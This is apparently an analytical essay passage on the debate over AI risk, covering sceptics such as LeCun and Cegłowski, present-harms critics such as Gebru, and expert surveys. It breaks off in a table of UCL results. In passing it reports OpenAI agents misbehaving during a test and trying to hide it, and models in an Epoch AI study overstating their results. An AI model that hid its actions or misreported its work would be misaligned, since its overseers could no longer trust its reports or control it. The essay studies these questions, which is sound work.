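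LeCun also expects gradual change. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI advances step by step in many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule people. He added that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That comparison depends on the safety standards, and LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Labs without that knowledge could fail to prevent avoidable accidents.

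The incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in the argument from slow adoption, because the OpenAI agents did their damage during a test, without any hospital or bank having to adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think known methods would have prevented the attack, but they are noticeably more cautious than in their guide of a year earlier. They now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

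They also say that much of their framework has held up. They had predicted that small failures would come before large ones, and the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. The public reaction was fierce. The agents were indeed clumsy, but nobody knows whether there will be enough warnings of this kind, or whether companies will change as a result. The original essay also leaves out military AI, where secrecy and the pressure of war could easily weaken the usual reasons for caution.

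### Whether current methods lead to AGI

LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist because he wanted to build something other than large language models. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he regards them as a dead end and that his company, AMI Labs, is working on "world models" instead. These are meant to understand their surroundings and predict what will happen next, which would let a robot do things nobody had trained it to do. In Seoul he said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, gave the best-known version of the argument that the danger is too distant to worry about. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

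In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport compares the discussion of superintelligence to a long talk at a bioethics conference about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why the speaker thought anyone was about to clone one. In the comments, a safety researcher who also doubts that language models lead to superintelligence replied that people should certainly be discussing fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and the sceptics among them thought it would take 15 years instead of five. The researcher added that brains work by some set of algorithms, so if language models fall short, people will look for methods that don't.

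This reply shows the main weakness of the claim about current methods. If the claim is true, the eventual system is further away, but it would not necessarily be safe. LeCun himself is trying to develop what he thinks those methods lack.

In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). Critics of the big AI companies often cite this figure, and it shows that such scepticism was mainstream among respondents. But the question was about scaling, meaning larger models with more data and computing power, so respondents who doubted that approach could still expect AGI soon by another route.

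AI has advanced a great deal since then. The *Remote Labor Index* of Mazeika and colleagues (2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The proof relies on a completely new construction, according to the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). It is hard to describe this as reproducing old knowledge, though LeCun did make an exception for mathematics. Newport's earlier remark that the best coding models struggled to get beyond basic demonstrations is also out of date.

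None of this refutes the 76% of respondents who doubted that scale alone would be enough. They may have been right. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven the growth in capabilities in recent years more than anything else. If so, their answer offers little reassurance to anyone who took it to mean that progress would stall, because researchers kept finding other ways to improve AI.

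### The insecure webcam

One of Cegłowski's arguments draws on his audience's daily experience. "We can't even build a secure webcam," he said. He asked how anyone could then write a permanent moral code for a machine that keeps redesigning itself, when the people who fear such machines say there will be only one chance. Earlier that year, an attacker had exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars from a project on Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software. Even code that experts had audited and people had used for years could hide crippling errors.

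MIRI answered that this is "a good reason not to try to do that". Its researchers wanted to avoid any plan that depends on solving ethics or getting everything right on the first try. They proposed giving early systems limited tasks, keeping their side effects small, and making them accept correction.

The two sides largely agree about webcams. Parnas and Joy had drawn on the same experience to argue that people should not trust machines with certain decisions, whereas Cegłowski used it to mock the idea that such machines were coming. Duncan (2026), a working software engineer, has a third reaction in *Who Owns the Machines?*, dismissing rogue superintelligence but worrying deeply about people using cheap AI to hack brittle infrastructure.

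Bad engineering is a reason to doubt the danger of AI only if it would stop a dangerous system from working at all. An insecure webcam still streams video, so shops sell it. Its manufacturer got the video right and the security wrong because customers notice a blank picture at once but may never notice an intruder. If AI development goes the same way, companies will produce very capable systems with poor safeguards, which is a reason to worry.

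Cegłowski did make an argument of that kind. He doubted that a system could stay sound through thousands of rounds of rewriting itself. Suppose each round has a 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal error. The chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1%. At that error rate, an intelligence explosion would probably end early. However, a system that tested each new version and went back to the previous one after a failure could survive many such errors. As in the webcam problem, the tests would catch versions that had become worse at their work much more reliably than versions that had become less safe.

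### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Newport calls self-improvement a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, when Good's paper appeared, and says it lets people avoid the technical details. Cegłowski gave technical reasons to doubt it. He argued that he couldn't become the best neurosurgeon in history by repeatedly operating on the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, because brains are too interconnected for him to find such a part. Trained neural networks seemed similar to him, since they were opaque and could be improved only by retraining them on more data. He also thought an AI would need a long childhood, because it would have to learn from the world at the world's pace.

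MIRI replied to the brain surgery point that software differs from brains in this respect, because a program that finds a faster way to do its own calculations can install the change and restart, or build a copy that has it. To answer the point about childhood, MIRI imagined an old doctor who had seen 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, which makes 100,000 visits. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of its records would have about 50,000 years of experience. The arithmetic is right, but records contain only what somebody wrote down, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge in organisations is never written down. MIRI partly agreed with the point about retraining on more data, and said that the problem deserved early work however far off such machines were.

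In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

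The two statements are hard to fully reconcile. Perhaps things changed in the weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu was using "self-improvement" loosely to mean any help AI gives in building its successors. Still, AI could write most of the code without transforming the pace of research. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, a 100-day project would take 64 days. Researchers would still spend 60 of those days deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

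Two other studies from October looked at those remaining parts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

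In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, the model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This measure of efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

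A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, because *TasteVal* measures how efficiently it investigates a problem it is given, while Epoch AI tested whether it could invent a method that advances the field. Neither result shows an intelligence explosion, but together with the code at DeepMind, they make it hard to argue that self-improvement is only a rhetorical device, since AI now does a good part of the work and is getting better at choosing experiments. The disagreement is increasingly about how much the work still done by humans slows everything down.

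Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their guide that even if AI sped up progress by improving its own design, it could not remove obstacles outside the computer, such as slow institutions and the difficulty of trying things on real people. That is a good reason to expect hospitals and banks to change slowly, but it is less reassuring about the labs. They test new models on their own computers before those institutions are involved, and faster research would leave their engineers less time to find out what each model does.

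## Why others worry more about how people use AI now

Many practitioners who don't expect AI to escape control are still alarmed by what companies and governments do with it. One of the best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team. She lost that job in 2020, TIME reports, after refusing to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is independent of the big companies.

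In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, cited the same paper in an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023), replying that the harms are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

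The harms also fall unequally. In a talk covered by Stanford HAI, Gebru gave the example of an office on the outskirts of Nairobi where about 200 people reviewed violent videos for Meta through a subcontractor. Some earned as little as $1.50 an hour, and many suffered mental trauma. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, said that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have", as quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

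An off switch doesn't reassure people who hold this view, because the harm they worry about comes from what the people in control want. An employer whose hiring tool unfairly rejects women, for example, can turn it off at any time, but may keep it because it saves money and the women never learn why they were rejected.

### Engineers who object to their own work

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They did not define "ethical". They received 115 responses, from people who had been coding for an average of 17 years, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Nothing on the published list involves a machine escaping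 control. But the question was about the respondents' own assignments, so an engineer who feared superintelligence would have had little reason to mention it.

The respondents were volunteers, and Widder and colleagues found some of them through channels about software ethics, so the numbers don't measure how common such concerns are. The interviews are more useful because they describe what happened after somebody objected.

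Companies were most willing to listen when the problem was a bug. One engineer reported an error in software that simulated construction cranes, and his employer investigated at once, because there had been several well-publicised crane accidents. The engineer also worked on software that decided which homes could get flood insurance. The client wanted it to round off each home's coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people cover. He suggested a third answer, "maybe", for homes near the boundary, so somebody could check them. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

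A researcher who feared that his team's face-identification system would be used for surveillance argued that the team was too small to build it. He persuaded the company to build an easier system that only checked whether two photographs showed the same person. An engineer on hospital software refused to release a rushed update that he thought would endanger patients, and management reconsidered. Some engineers deliberately did poor work, moved to another project or turned down job offers. Resigning occasionally ended a project, but in other cases the company hired a replacement.

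Money was a common obstacle to raising concerns, especially for people with families to support. Immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs risked having to leave the country if they couldn't find another job quickly. Hostile managers discouraged objections, and some engineers also found friendly managers hard to confront. Concerns about the whole business were the hardest to raise. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in complaining, because the only remedy would have been to close the company.

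*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey of a broader group: 217 software practitioners recruited through a paid survey site in August 2024 and January 2025, without selecting people who already had concerns. About 57% reported ethical issues in their employer's software, though only 8% reported several. Of the 181 who answered a further question, 38% said their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical. When respondents described the issues, privacy came up most often.

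Among those who had noticed a problem, a quarter could rarely or never intervene, but 61% felt their opinions were valued, a less bleak result than that of the earlier interviews. Olson and colleagues also found that women and members of other marginalised groups tended to report more ethical issues. This fits Mitchell's remark about privilege, but the evidence is weak because more than half the sample were either white men from the Global North or Black women from the Global South, which makes it hard to separate the effects of sex, race and country. The survey also covered all kinds of software, so the 57% does not measure concern about AI.

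### How risk specialists rank the dangers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to compare present harms with possible catastrophes, which neither survey asked practitioners to do. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

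Each expert rated the severity of the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments carry on as they are, along with the risk of AI pursuing its own goals.

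| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | outside the top five | about 17% |

AI pursuing its own goals was not among the top five risks, yet the experts thought it more likely to cause a catastrophe than false information, and about as likely as competition. The ranking used average severity, which counts every level of harm, so a risk that is almost certain to do moderate damage can outrank one that may do very little or a great deal. The experts thought that practical, affordable precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals to 9%.

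Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. AI pursuing its own goals was again outside the top five. Similarly, few of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' study named existential risk as their biggest worry.

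The ranking partly depends on how the study divides up the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" includes AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves, whether the cause is misuse or a system with the wrong goals, so it covers some of the fear of losing control. The five-year limit also leaves out anyone who expects the danger to come later. A loss of $100 billion is far less severe than extinction. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, and only nine of the participants worked at frontier AI companies.

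Still, the results support part of Gebru's case. The panel judged users and the general public most exposed to harm, and held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for preventing it. One expert chose biased systems, fraud and polluted information as top concerns because they are "unfolding right now". But most of the risks at the top of the two lists are large dangers that people would cause, such as AI-assisted weapons and extreme concentrations of power, rather than everyday harms or machines with goals of their own. A debate between "present harms" and "extinction" can easily overlook these dangers.

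Even a documented harm can be hard to measure. One panel member described a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. The panel member asked whether to count all those deaths as harm from the formula or to compare them with what would happen without it. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover.

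### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI scientists signed it. That July, three AI researchers from Montreal and a Google vice president (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) replied in the magazine *Noema* that making extinction a top priority would draw attention away from surveillance, biased systems and lost jobs. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws, researchers can study only so many problems, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are discussing.

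They also thought rules written with superintelligence in mind could make present problems worse. For example, a ban on publishing powerful models might help prevent a rogue AI, but it could also make AI systems less transparent and strengthen monopolies. They believed most of the people raising the alarm were sincere and hadn't considered these effects.

Gebru's co-author Emily Bender is harsher about the companies. In May 2026 she told the BBC that their warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and distracted from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the interview.

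Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. If the claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about immediate harms than the control group.

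Reading about extinction mostly did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18. The third experiment confirmed the rise for existential harm but found little or no change for immediate harm. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

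The participants were members of the public, so the experiments don't show how AI researchers choose what to work on. They also read only five headlines, which is very different from following years of public debate. Most importantly, they could rate both dangers highly, whereas a government drafting one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result does not settle how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

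Government actions in late 2023 give mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's current harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Days later, the British government held an international summit that concentrated on the most advanced systems and left harms such as bias largely to other bodies. Neither example shows what the governments would have done without the talk of extinction.

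The philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the idea that warnings of extinction distract people by creating hype and attracting investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people afraid. The analysis does accept that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves. That would be a good reason to distrust the executives, but it doesn't affect whether AI could cause extinction.

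### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

Richards and colleagues called extinction from AI "not an impossibility" and supported some research on it, but they thought it too unlikely to be a global priority. In their view, species usually drive others to extinction by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and AI was not in a position to do any of these. It depended on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. That would change only if machines took over everything from mining to chip factories, and people would have many chances to intervene before that happened.

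These are claims about facts, and worried practitioners dispute them. People may not recognise the moment to intervene, or may ignore it because automation is profitable. An AI system could also do irreversible damage by accident, without first working out whether it could survive alone.

The essay compares the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes avoiding it the top priority. Richards and colleagues rightly reject that reasoning, but the case for taking extinction seriously doesn't depend on an infinite loss. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of everyone dying amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The comparison with Pascal works only if the probability is far below 1%, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

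People who agree on the probability of extinction can still set different priorities. Suppose two researchers both put it at 5%. One thinks nobody can usefully prepare for systems that don't exist yet, but that a year of work on hiring software would save thousands of applicants from unfair rejection. The other thinks a year of safety research would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, which is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives. They disagree about what their work can achieve, and better evidence about safety research might bring them closer together.

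Evidence helps less when people disagree about values. Two people could accept every figure in the Delphi study and still choose different work. One may feel a stronger duty to people whom AI is already harming, or believe that companies should repair the damage they have done before anyone asks for money to prevent hypothetical disasters. The other may think that a death counts the same whenever it happens, and that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

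Their choices don't always conflict. Richards and colleagues expected nearly everyone to agree that autonomous AI should be kept out of the nuclear chain of command, since a flawed system could start a war without being very intelligent. Open models are a harder case, because restricting the release of a dangerous system may also keep independent researchers from examining it for bias.

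## What surveys of AI researchers show

The statements of LeCun, Gebru and the researchers at MIRI don't show how many of their colleagues agree with them, but two large surveys give a better idea. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely various outcomes were. A team at University College London (UCL) asked a wider group what worried them most. The two sets of answers conflict much less than people suggest when they cite the first as evidence that researchers fear extinction and the second as evidence that they don't.

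### Three rounds of the same questions

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so opinion can be followed over time. In the first two rounds, the team wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) that the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers that year and paid respondents $50 to encourage replies.

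| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
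| Share who want society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. In every round, the median respondent gave the "extremely bad" outcome 5%.

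Answers varied widely around that median. In 2023, 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, 20% put it at 5% or more but below 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This group, about a third of the whole sample, doesn't fit neatly on either side of the public argument.

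Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers moved their expected date for machines that can do every task 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. That date had moved by only one year in the previous six years. Researchers also brought forward their forecasts for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys.

Concern did not rise as respondents came to expect advanced AI sooner, even though an earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare. The median risk stayed at 5%, while the mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome dropped from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. Perhaps they saw the date and the danger as separate questions, or the chatbots of 2023 reassured some of them. The extra conferences probably don't explain the drop, because respondents from the original two gave answers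 very similar to everyone else's.

The respondents may also have changed, since each round went to whoever had published recently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, avoids this problem by returning to the same panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how the institute asked its panellists to revisit a question they had first answered in the summer of 2025.

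Respondents in the AI Impacts surveys were only partly convinced by several steps in the argument for danger. One question presented an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also saw only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of machines being able to do every task, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

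In 2023 Grace and colleagues also listed eleven traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043. The median respondent rated only one of them, taking actions to gain power, as less likely than not. That trait matters most to the argument that people could lose control of AI, so doubts about it may help explain why most estimates of the risk were fairly low.

### How much the wording matters

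Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every job only by 2116. This is puzzling because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three rounds and don't know what causes it. Before answering about all jobs, respondents had to think about four occupations, including surgeon and lorry driver, and then suggest one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs like surgery first may have made full automation seem further away.

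The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task. The other half estimated the chance that machines could do so within certain periods, such as 20 years. The first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, in about 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

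The choice between two reasonable questions can move the forecast date by 17 years, more than the shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still more trustworthy than the date, because the team used the same mixture of questions in both rounds. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was closer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Wording had a smaller effect on the estimates of risk. Each respondent answered the general question about outcomes and one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

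| What respondents estimated in 2023 | People asked | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

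Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But the people who were asked about losing control gave a median twice as high. This apparent inconsistency is partly an effect of how medians work. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. If 47% of a group say 10% or more, the median can be 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. The share of people answering 10% or more differed by only four percentage points between the two groups, which could easily happen by chance when each person answers one version of the question.

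It is harder to tell whether people mean 5% when they write it. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which survey respondents with college degrees estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers handle numbers more often than most people and may be less easily swayed. Still, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% without considering whether they mean one in a thousand.

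Other surveys of experts have produced different central estimates, though none close to zero. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers the question about long-run outcomes, and their 524 respondents gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, Karger's team asked a small group of AI specialists how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 3%. That year, Michael and colleagues asked 327 computational linguistics researchers whether a catastrophe was plausible instead of asking for a probability, and 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause one this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The evidence supports the 5% only as a rough figure, and 2% or 10% would not be surprising.

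Grace and colleagues acknowledge that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Their respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. Three years after the survey, OpenAI released the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, so the respondents' forecasts for mathematics were far too late. If they also underestimated how soon AI would gain other abilities, they may have based their risk estimates on a mistaken picture of the next few years. The risk isn't necessarily higher than they thought, though, because an engineer who was wrong about mathematics could still be right about whether people can keep AI under control.

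### Whether the questions were loaded

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and argued that framing them this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

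Except for the version about losing control, the questions are also vague about how AI would cause extinction, so respondents have to imagine their own scenarios. One person who answers 5% may be thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus, and another of machines that take over the economy.

Grace says critics misunderstand how much of the survey is about extinction. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and one of the two sets of extinction questions came at the end. The team also tested the questions beforehand by having people think aloud as they answered, which would have exposed many misunderstandings. As for the criticism that the extinction question was vague, the team asked three versions of it to show how much the details mattered.

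This answers the charge that the survey led people step by step towards the idea of extinction, but not all of Dietterich's objection. Asking for the probability of extinction brings it to mind, and some people who had never considered it may have given it a few per cent out of caution. They could have answered zero, however. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both the best and the worst outcomes, so at least a third were willing to rule one of them out. The survey is therefore better evidence of what researchers believe when asked than of what they think about the rest of the time.

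O'Donovan and colleagues object instead that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They point out that the group focuses on existential risk, and they argue that asking for probabilities reveals little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' views are. That last criticism seems too harsh, since much of what the survey found was uncertainty. As for privileged knowledge, Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. Even rough guesses are enough to disprove the often-repeated claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

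Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI safety, paid for the surveys. Grace argues that the team has little reason to please these funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. She adds that much of the money goes to paying respondents, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it deliberately.

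### The researchers who didn't reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted didn't take part. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results could be badly wrong. The simplest way to estimate how wrong they could be is to assume that everyone who didn't take part would have given the answer that changes the result most.

Of every 100 people invited to take the survey, 15 replied, and about nine of those (58%) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share among everyone invited would be 9% if none of the other 85 would have given that answer, and 94% if all of them would have. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the survey can't narrow that range.

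The exact median is quite sensitive to differences between the researchers who replied and those who didn't. Of the 15% who replied, 58% gave at least 5%. If *x* is the share of the others who would have done so, the share among everyone invited is 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × *x*, which falls below half once *x* is less than about 49%. A difference of nine or ten percentage points between the two groups would therefore be enough to push the median below 5%.

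The finding that a large minority is seriously worried is more reliable. If people who didn't reply were only half as likely as respondents to give an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more (19% rather than 38%), 22% of everyone invited would still give that answer. About 1,000 published AI researchers did give it, whatever the people who didn't reply think.

Grace gives several reasons to think the real bias is small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people couldn't have replied because the survey covered risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the second set of extinction questions, the medians would still be 5%. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also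 gave a median of 5%, so committed safety researchers can't be responsible for the overall median.

That last argument covers enthusiasts who were keen to reply, but not sceptics like Dietterich who refused. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents didn't reply because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it is, if all of those people would have put the risk below 5%, and if the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, then the share giving at least 5% falls from 58% to 53% and the median doesn't change. The sceptics would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents to bring the median below 5%. That is possible, but it would take much more deliberate refusal than anyone has found.

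Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply. They gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have pulled the overall estimate down.

### What worries researchers most

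O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL did not ask respondents to estimate probabilities. They listed the 165,226 people who wrote 43,325 papers and invited a random sample of 99,516. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the full analysis came out in March 2026. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The questions were only in English, and respondents were not paid.

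The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited. The team analysed only the 4,260 completed surveys (4.3%) from people who had agreed to a consent form, which is why Grace puts the UCL response rate at 4%. The completion rate for the 2023 AI Impacts survey was about 14%, so a researcher invited by AI Impacts was more than two and a half times as likely to finish.

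The key question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up a list of categories, which the team discussed and revised before sorting all 3,718 answers. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The table gives the eight most common categories, followed by five that might include fear of advanced AI.

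| Worry | Share of answers | What people meant |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Criminals, armies or companies using AI to do harm |
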